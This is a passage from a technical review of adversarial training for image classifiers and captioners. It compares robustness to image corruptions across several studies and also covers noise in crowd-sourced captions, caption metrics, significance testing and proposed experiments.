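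The table also shows why adversarial training and noise training should have different effects. Adversarial training that increases the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.48 would cut the error rate under noise from one in a hundred to one in a million. If noise training cut that rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the distance would grow by only a third. This is consistent with the results of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose digit network still failed on most FGSM images after training on random noise.

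Real boundaries aren't flat, and the formula has to hold over a distance of nearly 40 to be exact. If a model made no errors within 38.8 of a photograph and only errors beyond that distance, it would misclassify about half of the photograph's noisy copies, yet no small change to the clean photograph could cause an error.

A weaker link remains even then. According to Kireev and colleagues, Ford and colleagues (2019) proved that any errors under Gaussian noise imply small adversarial perturbations. In the imagined case, those perturbations exist around the noisy copies rather than around the clean photograph. Most of the noisy copies lie very close to the dividing surface.

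The theory thus gives a reason to expect some transfer to Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently. It does not cover blur, fog or poor light, which change neighbouring pixels together.

### A gain on small images

Kireev and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, and measured accuracy on clean and corrupted images. They used one-step attacks and searched for the best training budget in each case. The results are in percent:

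| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on each pixel | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on total length | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM training at 1/255 raised accuracy on corrupted images by eight points. This is the best evidence that one-step training can help with image noise. The result is a little surprising because the network was trained on pixel changes of at most one level, yet its accuracy improved on images with changes of ten or twenty levels.

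The flat-boundary formula helps explain this. In one experiment, Kireev and colleagues limited the total length of the change to 0.1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8 on a CIFAR-10 image, 28 times that limit. But if the boundary is flat and 0.1 away, that distance is two standard deviations of the noise, so only about 2% of the noisy copies would cross it.

The gain depends heavily on the perturbation budget, and the network that best resists attacks is not the one that best handles corruption. At 8/255, the usual choice in research on attacks, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 73.8%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. Kireev and colleagues trained that network with ten-step PGD to keep catastrophic overfitting out of the comparison. They explain the result by saying that a larger budget lowers clean accuracy, and that accuracy on corrupted images falls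 with it.

On ImageNet-100, the improvement was a negligible 0.2 points, and 0.9 points with the length limit isn't much better. Corruption lowered the ordinary network's score by 39 points, so there was plenty of room to improve.

Adversarial training affected accuracy and also how closely the network's confidence matched it. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training with a limit on the change to each pixel reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.6% to 10.8%. On ImageNet-100, the same kind of training widened the gap from 10.0% to 12.4%.

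In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, training on a mix of clean and noisy images gave 85.0% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 83.4% for the better form of adversarial training. Noise training also takes less computation because it doesn't need a gradient with respect to the image.

The comparison somewhat favours noise training because it overlaps with the test corruptions. Adversarial training with the length limit raised average accuracy on all four groups of corruptions, including the weather and digital groups, where noise training lowers accuracy. Still, for a team that mainly wants better results on grainy photographs, adding grain is a better first step than adversarial training.

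### A collapsed network on corrupted images

Catastrophic overfitting is unlikely at a budget as small as 1/255. Rashid and Rivas used at least 12.75/255, where it is a real risk, so we need to know how a network that has overfit this way handles noisy images.

Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, happened to measure this. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, and the one trained with plain FGSM collapsed. These are the accuracies in percent, with both attacks at 8/255:

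| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1 | not reported | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| FGSM, collapsed | 90.0 | 97.1 | 1.5 | 84.4 |
| PGD | 82.8 | 60.0 | 44.4 | 78.9 |
| PGD and clean images | 84.7 | 61.4 | 54.3 | 80.8 |

The collapsed network has almost perfect accuracy under FGSM but almost none under PGD. On corrupted images, it does about as well as a network with no adversarial training, so none of its gain against FGSM carried over. That gain was probably around 30 points, since an ordinary ResNet-18 in the same paper had 66.9% accuracy under FGSM.

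Tan and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so the 0.8-point difference between the collapsed network and the ordinary one may be chance. But a large benefit for corrupted images would have been visible.

The PGD-trained network, the one with real adversarial robustness, scored lowest on corrupted images because it started from a much lower clean score. It lost only 3.9 points from that score, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary network and 5.6 for the collapsed one.

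A test on corrupted images can't replace a PGD test, because in this experiment the two would have ranked the FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks in opposite orders.

The accuracy levels aren't comparable with those of Kireev and colleagues, whose ordinary network scored more than ten points lower on the same corruptions. But both papers report real adversarial robustness at 8/255 and no gain on corrupted images.

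### Why grain and fog pull in different directions

The averages in these studies combine gains on some corruptions with losses on others. Tan and colleagues report that their PGD-trained network had 82.1% accuracy on shot noise, nearly the same as on clean images, but only 71.0% on fog. The ordinary network had 75.5% accuracy on Gaussian noise and 92.2% on reduced contrast. The PGD-trained network did not exceed 83% on any corruption, so it was at least nine points less accurate than the ordinary network on low-contrast images.

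Kireev and colleagues also found that accuracy on images altered by fog or contrast changes fell with every method they compared, including the small-budget adversarial training that greatly improved accuracy on average.

A common explanation uses spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Grain has high frequencies, and fog mostly affects low ones. Four neighbouring pixels show the difference:

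| | Pixel values | Averages of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| With grain | 108, 92, 108, 92 | 100, 100 |
| With haze | 108, 108, 108, 108 | 108, 108 |

A network that averages neighbouring pixels no longer reacts to the grain and becomes harder to fool with changes that alternate from pixel to pixel. But it can no longer use fine detail, so it depends more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken. Tan and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues (2019), among others, for this kind of trade-off between high and low frequencies.

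Their remedy suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. They split each image into amplitudes, which give the strength of each frequency, and phases, which give its position. Then they trained on images that combined the clean image's phases with the attacked image's amplitudes. The network trained with FGSM as the attack had 90.0% accuracy on clean images, 39.9% under PGD and 86.2% on corrupted images, slightly more than ordinary training achieved. Its accuracy was 34 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, which leaves some doubt about how much robustness would remain under AutoAttack.

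The frequency explanation predicts a mixed result for a photograph of a dim kitchen. Poor light adds grain and reduces contrast. Adversarial training may help with the grain, but it hurts performance when contrast is low.

### Captioners with robust encoders

Malik and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on captioning. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to COCO photographs and compared LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder and with four adversarially trained ones, all trained at 4/255. These are some of the percentages by which CIDEr fell:

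| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXL-G | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 | 31.2 |
| Shot noise | 27.9 | 53.3 | 50.4 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 47.0 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
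| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 24.3 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 34.2 | 35.7 |

FARE lost more than half of its score on 11 of the 15 corruptions, and Sim-CLIP on 8. Both lost less than CLIP on only two, JPEG compression and elastic distortion. AdvXL-G lost less than CLIP on five: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, glass blur, elastic distortion and JPEG compression.

These percentages need careful reading, because they compare the strongest corruption with the mildest one instead of with the clean photograph:

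$$\text{drop} = \frac{S_1 - S_5}{S_1}$$

Here S₁ and S₅ are the scores at severities 1 and 5. The calculation leaves out any damage done by the mildest corruption. Suppose one captioner scores 120 on clean photographs, 115 at severity 1 and 80 at severity 5, while another scores 110, 70 and 50. The calculated drop is 30% for the first and 29% for the second, although the second has lost more than half of its clean score.

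Malik and colleagues don't give the scores behind the percentages. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that the mildest corruption does no harm, so that each captioner starts from its clean COCO score in their main comparison. These would then be the CIDEr scores at severity 5:

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-G | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 48 | 78 | 83 |
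| JPEG compression | 108 | 100 | 106 | 117 |
| Fog | 104 | 17 | 47 | 47 |
| Contrast | 83 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

On this estimate, AdvXL-G is slightly worse than CLIP on Gaussian noise, even though its score fell by a smaller percentage, because its clean score was lower. A better estimate of the starting scores could reverse the small differences on noise, but not the larger ones on fog and contrast. For CLIP to finish as low as the others under reduced contrast, the mildest level would already have to cut its score from 121 to about 10.

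Adversarially trained encoders at best match CLIP on grain, may do somewhat better on compressed photographs, and do far worse when contrast is low. The results on grain also count against the linear model. FARE lost more to Gaussian noise than CLIP did, but if the linear model were right, it would have lost less because it resists attacks much better.

The frequency explanation does better, since it fits the small losses to compression and the severe losses to fog and contrast. But it doesn't fit the results for defocus and motion blur. Both remove fine detail, so they should matter less to an encoder that makes little use of it, yet all four robust encoders lost more than CLIP did to both.

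Results on questions about images are similar but less extreme. On VQAv2, reduced contrast lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 13% with CLIP and by 31% to 39% with the robust encoders. Shot noise lowered it by 18% with CLIP and only 8% with AdvXL-G. But AdvXL-G's advantage on noise isn't consistent. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy less with AdvXL-G than with CLIP on VQAv2 (13% against 19%), but slightly more on OKVQA (18% against 17%).

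In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues wrote that large robust encoders make a model more resilient to common corruptions. The later paper specifies that the comparison is with FARE and Sim-CLIP, and says that the advantage holds across all corruption types. Contrast is an exception, because FARE lost slightly less than AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L. Ordinary CLIP had the smallest average loss of all, which matters to someone choosing an encoder for poor photographs.

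The experiment also leaves out the kind of model that Rashid and Rivas trained. The corruption results cover robust encoders attached to an ordinarily trained language model, not the versions of LLaVA that Malik and colleagues adversarially trained as a whole.

### Photographs taken by blind people

The strongest hint of a benefit on real photographs comes from VizWiz. Malik and colleagues used its questions, not its captions, and tested each version of LLaVA without any attack. These are the accuracies in percent:

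| Encoder | VQAv2 | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.46 | 43.55 |
| FARE | 67.10 | 43.65 |
| Sim-CLIP | 65.08 | 42.49 |
| AdvXL-G | 67.50 | 41.08 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 72.38 | 42.27 |

Replacing CLIP with FARE lowers accuracy by more than eight points on VQAv2, whose COCO photographs are mostly sharp and well framed. It doesn't seem to lower accuracy on VizWiz, whose photographs are blurred and badly framed. In terms of effective robustness, FARE does better on VizWiz than its general accuracy would predict.

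Each score is based on 500 images, so an accuracy near 43% has a margin of error of about four points. The difference between the two models would also have a margin of about four points if both answered the same questions and exactly one was right on a fifth of them. FARE's loss on VQAv2 is too large to be chance, but on VizWiz FARE could be a few points better or worse than CLIP.

The details of training matter just as much. Malik and colleagues also trained versions of LLaVA in which they updated all the language model's weights instead of a small added set. This lowered accuracy on VizWiz from 43.55% to 38.79% with CLIP and from 40.41% to 33.31% with AdvXL-H, but changed accuracy on VQAv2 by less than a point with either encoder. With all weights updated, FARE scored 42.64% on VizWiz, almost four points above CLIP. VizWiz accuracy is a poor basis for conclusions about the encoder because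 it can change by five or seven points when the encoder stays the same.

The questions differ too, because some VizWiz photographs don't contain the answer and the correct reply is then "unanswerable". A model that extracts less information from images might give that reply more often and gain points on the photographs that are hardest to read. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether this happens.

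LLaVA was less accurate with the adversarially trained encoders on TextVQA, another of the paper's datasets, which asks about writing in photographs, such as the words on a sign or a package. Its accuracy was 42.86% with CLIP, 38.98% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.00% with FARE and 22.64% with AdvXL-G. Many blind people who send photographs to a service like VizWiz want to know which can or medicine they are holding, and for them a loss of 12 or 20 points in reading text could easily outweigh a small gain on blurred pictures.

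### What accounts for the disagreement

The training budget explains part of it. Kireev and colleagues kept the network and images the same, and an eight-point gain at a budget of 1/255 became a slight loss at 8/255. The attack also changed from FGSM to PGD, but they note that the two work about equally well at small budgets, so the switch is unlikely to be the reason. Tan and colleagues used 8/255 for their PGD training, and Malik and colleagues tested encoders trained at 4/255. None of these researchers tested a captioner whose encoder was trained at 1/255, so a smaller budget might do better.

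The budget can't be the whole explanation, because Kireev and colleagues also searched for the best budget on ImageNet-100 and gained almost nothing. The photographs there are larger and the corruptions are stronger. The strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 97 levels on larger photographs, compared with 25 on CIFAR-10. A model that is robust somewhat beyond its training budget may handle the weaker noise but not the stronger. Noise strength is a likely cause, but it isn't established, because the two datasets also differ in their classes and in how detailed their images are.

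The amount of training data seems to affect how well captioners withstand image corruption. FARE's encoder had only two epochs of adversarial training on ImageNet, while the AdvXL encoders trained on web-scale sets of attacked images. Between the mildest and the strongest corruption, FARE lost 52% of its score on average, the two AdvXL encoders lost 34% and 36%, and CLIP lost 24%. Size alone doesn't explain the remaining gap between AdvXL and CLIP, because AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP.

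CLIP also has less to gain from adversarial training than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, because it already tolerates some noise. Kireev and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on a huge collection of images and captions makes a model more robust to common corruptions. When Malik and colleagues added moderate random noise to clean photographs, LLaVA with CLIP performed almost as well as before. Adversarial training can still make such an encoder less accurate on clean photographs.

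The effect of adversarial training depends most consistently on the type of noise. It tended to help with grain and compression, though not for every encoder, and it hurt performance on fog and low contrast in all three groups' experiments. A study that tests mostly grain and compression will therefore make adversarial training look better than one that includes weather and contrast, even if both use the same model.

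Most of these differences are unfavourable to Rashid and Rivas's captioner. Its budget was at least twelve times the one that helped on CIFAR-10, its photographs are larger, and its adversarial training used COCO or Flickr8k instead of billions of web images. It might still have become better at describing grainy photographs, but its gain against FGSM is little reason to expect that, and it may well have become worse at describing low-contrast ones.

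## Noise in crowd-sourced captions

Captions have faults of their own, which depend on how researchers hired, instructed and checked the writers. The captions for Flickr8k, COCO and VizWiz all came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small tasks for small fees, but the researchers' checks varied widely.

### Hiring and checking the writers

Flickr8k's captioning procedure was a response to a disappointing first attempt with another collection, PASCAL. Rashtchian, Young and colleagues (2010), in *Collecting Image Annotations Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, paid workers ten cents to describe ten PASCAL photographs. Of the 5,000 captions, 2.5% were blank, and many others had poor English or left out the main subject. The researchers then hired more workers to vote on each caption's grammar and spelling, but the workers' majority vote matched the majority vote of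 three experts on only 65.1% of the sentences.

A test for the writers worked better. It had forty questions on spelling, grammar and which of two captions described a picture better, and about a third of the people who took it failed. Only workers in the United States who had passed could write the second set of captions for the same photographs. These are the results on 600 captions from each set:

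| | Untested workers | Tested US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Captions flagged by a spell-checker | 13.0% | 4.2% |
| Captions with English acceptable to most of the experts | 75.5% | 97.0% |

The second group also earned twice as much per caption, so the test may not explain the whole improvement. The test still saved money, since an acceptable caption from a tested worker cost about 2.1 cents, while each untested caption that passed the vote cost about 3.5 cents, including the votes. Rashtchian and colleagues therefore used the test for Flickr8k, whose photographs they picked by hand to show people and animals in action.

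For COCO, Chen and colleagues told workers not to name people, guess what had happened before or after the picture, or imagine what anyone might be saying. They don't describe any test of the workers' English.

The VizWiz team hired only workers with more than 500 earlier tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 95%. According to *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, a program enforced an eight-word minimum and rejected captions that had more than one sentence or began with phrases such as "There is". The team also read captions from workers who behaved suspiciously, for example by working unusually fast or being the only one of five to call a photograph unrecognisable. They blocked workers whose captions they judged poor.

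The analysis excludes about 27,000 of the 195,905 responses. In roughly 24,600 of these, the respondent pressed the button for unrecognisable photographs, so only a little over 1% of all responses were excluded for other reasons.

Most of these checks concern how a caption is written. Rashtchian and colleagues' voters didn't see the photographs, so they would have passed a fluent caption that named the wrong animal.

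### Spelling mistakes, wrong objects and missing details

Misspellings are the easiest errors to count and probably the least harmful. Researchers commonly drop every word that occurs fewer than five times in COCO, which removes most unusual misspellings before training. Automatic correction can make captions worse. Rashtchian and colleagues' spell-checker flagged 78 captions by untested workers and changed the misspelling in 27 of them to a word the writer hadn't meant. In VizWiz, a spell-checker found unknown words in 14% of the captions, and the researchers replaced each word with the spell-checker's most confident suggestion. Many VizWiz photographs show packages with brand names, so some of these words may have been correct.

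Captions that name the wrong object are harder to count, because someone has to compare each caption with the picture. For one VizWiz photograph of a purple drink, one worker wrote Powerade and another wrote Gatorade. These are competing brands, so at least one caption is wrong.

A correct caption can still leave out what the photographer wanted to know. VizWiz offers an unusual measure of such omissions because most of its photographers also asked a question. The VizWiz researchers took 24,842 answerable questions and searched the captions for the most common answer to each. At least one of the five captions contained that answer for 33% of the questions. Exact matching misses paraphrases, but a separate qualitative analysis gave a similar figure, 32%.

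Captions that belong to a different picture are mainly a problem on the web. *Noise-Aware Image Captioning with Progressively Exploring Mismatched Words* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of noisy examples in Conceptual Captions, a large web collection, at roughly 3% to 20%. People who upload their own photographs also rarely write captions that describe what the picture shows. *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) reports that, in a sample of 100 captions from the SBU collection, 67 gave information that the photograph couldn't show, such as names, and another 23 described only a small detail or were just commentary.

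COCO also has the opposite fault of not linking some captions to photographs they fit. "A man rides a wave on a surfboard" may describe dozens of COCO photographs, but COCO links each caption only to the photograph it was written for, so a search engine loses points for returning any of the others. To find such missing links, *ECCV Caption* (2022) had five models propose matches for about 2,600 test captions and photographs, and 970 workers then checked 43,200 pairs. Every batch of twenty included one known match and one known mismatch to catch careless workers. The method can find only matches that at least one model ranked in its top five.

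Much of the variation among captions isn't error at all. For one Flickr8k photograph of a cyclist in mid-air, some writers mention the crowd, one mentions that the bicycle is yellow, and others mention neither. Chen and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which each person mentions a visible thing with probability p. The chance that none of k references mentions it is then

$$(1-p)^k$$

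If three in ten people would mention the crowd in a photo, a single reference caption leaves it out 70% of the time, and five references all leave it out 17% of the time. In those cases, a captioner that correctly mentions the crowd gets no credit. Chen and colleagues found that the proportion of people who would mention a word is high for words like "elephant" and low for adjectives like "bright".

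### Wrong captions as training targets

Discarding every suspicious caption from the training set would also discard useful words, since "a cat runs on the grass" may be wrong only about the animal. Fu and colleagues therefore estimate how reliable each word is.

Their method, NIC, gives a word two scores. One is high if the model is confident about the next word after reading this one. For the other, the model continues the caption from its own predictions, and the score is high if these predictions fit the rest of the human caption. The method combines the scores ε₁ and ε₂ and mixes the human word y with the model's own prediction p̂:

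$$\tilde{y} = \epsilon\, y + (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{p}, \qquad \epsilon = h\,(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2)$$

The factor h starts near 1 and falls during training, so the model relies on the human captions at first and on its own predictions later. Suppose h is 0.5 and the photograph shows a dog. If the word "runs" scores 0.9 on both measures, ε is 0.9 and the target is still mostly "runs". If "cat" scores 0.3 and 0.2, ε is 0.25, so three quarters of the target comes from the model's own prediction, which by now may favour "dog".

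Fu and colleagues tested this on COCO after randomly disrupting 80% of the training captions, and on about 150,000 web photographs with their original captions. The comparison is PureT, the captioner on which they built NIC. The last column adds a second stage of training that directly maximises CIDEr:

| Training captions | Method | CIDEr after ordinary training | CIDEr after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
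| COCO, 80% disrupted | PureT | 56.2 | 83.0 |
| COCO, 80% disrupted | NIC | 62.4 | 88.3 |
| Web captions | PureT | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| Web captions | NIC | 93.6 | 95.5 |

NIC's gains are consistent, but at 80% noise most of the loss remains. An older captioner scored 111.7 after ordinary training on clean COCO captions, so the noise probably lowered PureT's score by at least 55 points, of which NIC recovered about six. At 20% noise, which is closer to the estimates for web data, Fu and colleagues describe NIC as competitive with PureT trained on clean captions.

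A method that relies on the model's predictions can also reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model mistakes wolves for dogs, its predictions may override captions in which people correctly wrote "wolf".

*Validity-Based Sampling and Smoothing Methods for Multiple Reference Image Captioning* (Nagasawa, Watanabe and Iyatomi, 2021) addresses disagreement among captions of the same photograph. The method measures how similar each caption is to the others and trains more often on the most similar ones. If five captions have similarities of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, it selects the least similar caption 9% of the time, instead of the 20% expected from uniform sampling. It also gives the model partial credit for words that other captions have in the same position. Together, the two changes raised CIDEr on COCO from 111.7 to 114.3, averaged over five training runs.

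This gain is hard to interpret because CIDEr also rewards agreement among captions. A model that learns to write what most people write will score higher, even if an unusual caption was the most informative.

### References as a faulty yardstick

The number of references strongly affects some scores. In the table below, the captions under test are by people. The rows for 5 and 40 references come from Chen and colleagues. The top row comes from *Learning to Describe Differences Between Pairs of Similar Images* (2018) and probably uses a single reference:

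| References per photograph | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 1 | 0.38 | 0.08 | |
| 5 | 0.663 | 0.217 | 0.854 |
| 40 | 0.880 | 0.471 | 0.910 |

BLEU-4 more than doubles when the number of reference captions increases from 5 to 40, while CIDEr-D, which averages over the references, rises by only 7%. BLEU scores are therefore comparable only when the number of references is the same.

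A mismatched reference also lowers the average similarity score more than it lowers BLEU. If a model's caption has a similarity of 0.5 to each of five references, and one is replaced by a caption from another photograph with a similarity of zero, the average falls to 0.4. BLEU falls much less because the model's caption can still match the other four references.

Random errors in the references tend to shrink the differences between captioners. Suppose two captioners' captions have average similarities to the references of 0.50 and 0.46. If a tenth of the references become useless and captions score zero against them, the averages fall to 0.45 and 0.414, and the difference shrinks from 0.040 to 0.036. Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain a large gain after adversarial training. A change in style is a bigger concern, because a captioner that switches to safe, common phrases may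 score higher without describing the photographs any better.

Hodosh and colleagues found that BLEU and ROUGE, another overlap score, correlated poorly with human judgement, and concluded that researchers shouldn't automate the evaluation of generated captions. Vedantam and colleagues tested how well such scores match people's judgements about which captions are most alike. Agreement for a single-word version of ROUGE rose from 0.63 with one reference caption to 0.77 with five. ROUGE and CIDEr kept improving up to about 50 references. Single-word BLEU got worse with more references, probably because a poor caption has more chances to match a poor reference.

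Both studies are more than a decade old and used captions from people and early systems, but BLEU and CIDEr still count only overlapping words. Human judgements can also be affected, because in some studies people compare a caption with the references instead of the photograph, and *SPICE* (2016) warns that this may add noise if the references vary in quality.

### Is a BLEU difference of 0.034 more than chance?

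On Flickr8k's test photographs, Rashid and Rivas's captioner scored 0.215 after full adversarial training and 0.181 with the encoder frozen. Whether that difference of 0.034 would survive on other photographs is a question for a paired bootstrap:

1. For each test photograph, store both captioners' matching word sequences, total word sequences and caption lengths.
2. Draw as many photographs as the test set contains, with replacement. From photographs A, B and C, one draw might be A, C and C.
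3. Add up the stored counts for the drawn photographs, calculate one BLEU score per captioner, and subtract.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Using the same draw for both captioners makes the test paired. If a draw contains many easy photographs, both scores rise, so the difference between them changes less than it would with separate draws.

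Rashid and Rivas don't publish their captions, so the range here rests on assumptions. Suppose the test set has 1,000 photographs, the contribution of one photograph to either captioner's score has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two contributions have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the difference is then

$$s = \sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.25^2 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.25^2} = 0.25$$

Dividing the spread by √1000 gives a standard error of 0.0079. The bootstrap range would be about 0.034 ± 0.015, or 0.019 to 0.049, which excludes zero. Without the correlation, it would be 0.012 to 0.056. The adversarially trained captioner's lead of 0.0078 over the baseline on COCO is much harder to establish. With the same spread, excluding zero would take about 3,950 photographs.

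The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of photographs, but a second training run could give a different result on the same photographs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and we compare one full-training run with the average of three frozen-encoder runs, the range widens to 0.007–0.061.

It also treats the reference captions as fixed. A tester can check how much the difference depends on individual writers by leaving out one reference per photograph and recalculating it, then repeating this for each of the five. If the sign changes, the result depends too heavily on the wording of a few people.

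### One person's wording in the attack

FGSM raises the loss on one reference caption, and the words in it with the lowest predicted probability influence the gradient most. If the decoder gives a word probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's logit has magnitude 1 − p.

Suppose a photograph shows a running dog, but the reference is "a cat runs":

| | a | cat | runs |
|---|---|---|---|
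| Probability | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Pull on the word's score | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The wrong word, "cat", accounts for about 70% of the total pull. The effect on the pixels also depends on the rest of the network, but the attack will probably use much of its budget to make "cat" even less likely, which does little harm to a captioner that would not have written "cat" anyway. An unusual but correct word, such as "meadow" for a lawn, can also divert the attack.

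Caption noise can weaken the attacks used in adversarial training and, at test time, make a captioner look more robust than it is. Attacking with several reference captions, as Malik and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

### Should adversarial training help with caption noise?

Adversarial training changes only the photograph, so it can't correct a wrong caption. It could still help indirectly by changing how much the model learns from wrong captions.

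Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, found that neural network classifiers become more vulnerable to adversarial attacks when they fit wrong labels. For example, three dog photographs might differ only in the value of one pixel, which is 0, 10 or 20, with the middle photograph wrongly labelled "cat". A network that fits all three labels might switch from "dog" to "cat" at 5 and back at 15. Changing the pixel by five levels could then cause an error on either correctly labelled photograph, which wouldn't happen without the wrong label.

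Adversarial training could make this better or worse. With a budget of 8 levels, the network has to output "dog" up to 8 and "cat" from 2 onwards, which is impossible because the ranges overlap. If correctly labelled dogs greatly outnumber mislabelled ones, it will probably fit the correct labels instead of the wrong ones. With a budget of 4, it has to output "dog" up to 4, "cat" from 6 to 14, and "dog" from 16. These ranges don't overlap, so it can fit all of them, and it learns the wrong answer over a wider range.

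Real photographs usually differ from each other by far more than 8 levels in many pixels, so direct conflicts of this kind should be rare. Adversarial training might still discourage memorisation, because it gives the network more to learn with the same number of weights. In Rashid and Rivas's results, adversarial training nearly closed the gap between training and test scores, which would fit this explanation. But a smaller gap doesn't show that the captioner ignored wrong captions in particular.

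The quality of the text can also affect robustness to image attacks. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adversarially trained CLIP's vision encoder on ImageNet at 4/255. Their attack pushes the image's features away from the original ones and from the features of a caption, and the encoder learns to resist this. These are the average accuracies under AutoAttack on 16 other classification datasets:

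| Text that guides the attack in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 22.4 |
| Class labels | 23.3 |
| Captions by a smaller captioning model | 24.7 |
| Captions by a larger captioning model | 25.8 |
| The same captions, nouns only | 25.6 |
| The same captions, without adjectives and adverbs | 24.3 |
| The same captions, with the words shuffled | 24.0 |

Detailed captions raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points over training without text. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, but keeping only the nouns, which removes those words and many others, lowered it by just 0.2. Differences of about a point may therefore be due to chance.

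With a larger CLIP encoder, training on captions did not raise the average score (24.7%, compared with 25.5% for FARE). That average depends heavily on one set of medical images, on which FARE scored 48.0% both with and without the attack, possibly because it gave the same answer every time. Without that dataset, the caption-trained encoder averages 24.3% and FARE averages 23.5%.

These experiments concern how much useful detail a caption contains. Models wrote all the captions, and Waseda and colleagues did not swap captions between photographs. The results suggest that better text can improve adversarial training, but they do not show whether adversarial training can make up for bad text.

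### Swapping captions on purpose

A direct test is to damage a known share of the training captions and compare an ordinary captioner with an adversarially trained one. Suppose there are 6,000 training photographs with five captions each:

1. Pick 10% of the 30,000 captions at random and exchange them among the photographs, making sure that none ends up with its own photograph. Extend the selection to 20% and then to 40%, so that the larger sets include the smaller ones.
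2. Train both captioners on the intact captions and at each of the three noise levels, with the same swaps for both. With three runs of each, this takes 24 training runs.
3. Score all of them on clean test photographs with intact references.
4. Compare how much each captioner loses between 0% and each noise level.

If adversarial training doesn't change a captioner's sensitivity to wrong captions, the ordinary and adversarially trained captioners should lose about the same number of CIDEr points as caption noise increases. If the ordinary captioner falls from 100 to 82 when 40% of the captions are wrong, and the adversarially trained one falls from 92 to 81, adversarial training has made the captioner less sensitive. The ordinary captioner still writes better captions, at least up to that noise level.

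The damage may not grow evenly, because each photograph has five captions:

| Captions swapped | Number | Photographs with at least three wrong captions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 6,000 | 5.8% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 31.7% |

At 10%, nearly every photograph keeps a correct majority, so both captioners may lose too little to tell them apart.

The tester knows which captions are wrong, so memorisation is easy to measure. For each swapped caption, the tester compares the caption's loss under a captioner trained on intact captions with its loss under one trained on the swap. A fall from 40 to 35 means the second captioner learned little from the wrong caption, while a fall from 40 to 5 means it nearly memorised the caption. An APGD attack on the same captioners would show whether memorising wrong captions also makes a captioner easier to attack, as Sanyal and colleagues' results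 for classifiers suggest.

Random swaps are probably easier to resist than real mistakes. Three random captions on a dog photograph might disagree with one another, mentioning a pizza, a train and a tennis match, while the two correct ones both mention a dog. Human errors are more plausible and may agree, as when several people mistake the same wolf for a dog. Fu and colleagues also used a harder kind of swap, which exchanges captions only between photographs containing the same type of object. Running the test with both kinds of swap would show whether a captioner resists only the captions that are obviously wrong.

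## Designing a test that shows what caused a gain

Rashid and Rivas's adversarially trained captioner differed from their ordinary one in three ways: it had more training images, half of them had altered pixels, and the alterations followed the gradient. Any of these differences could raise a score, so even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the attack caused it. Finding the cause requires training more captioners that differ in fewer ways.

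### Five captioners

All five start from the same weights, including any random layers between encoder and decoder. They train on the same photographs and captions, in the same order, for the same number of updates. Half of each batch is clean, and the other half depends on the captioner:

1. **Ordinary training** uses a second set of clean copies.
2. **Random-sign noise** moves every pixel value up or down by ε, as if by coin toss.
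3. **Gaussian augmentation** adds Gaussian noise with a chosen σ.
4. **One-step adversarial training** uses FGSM at budget ε.
5. **Multi-step adversarial training** uses PGD at the same budget.

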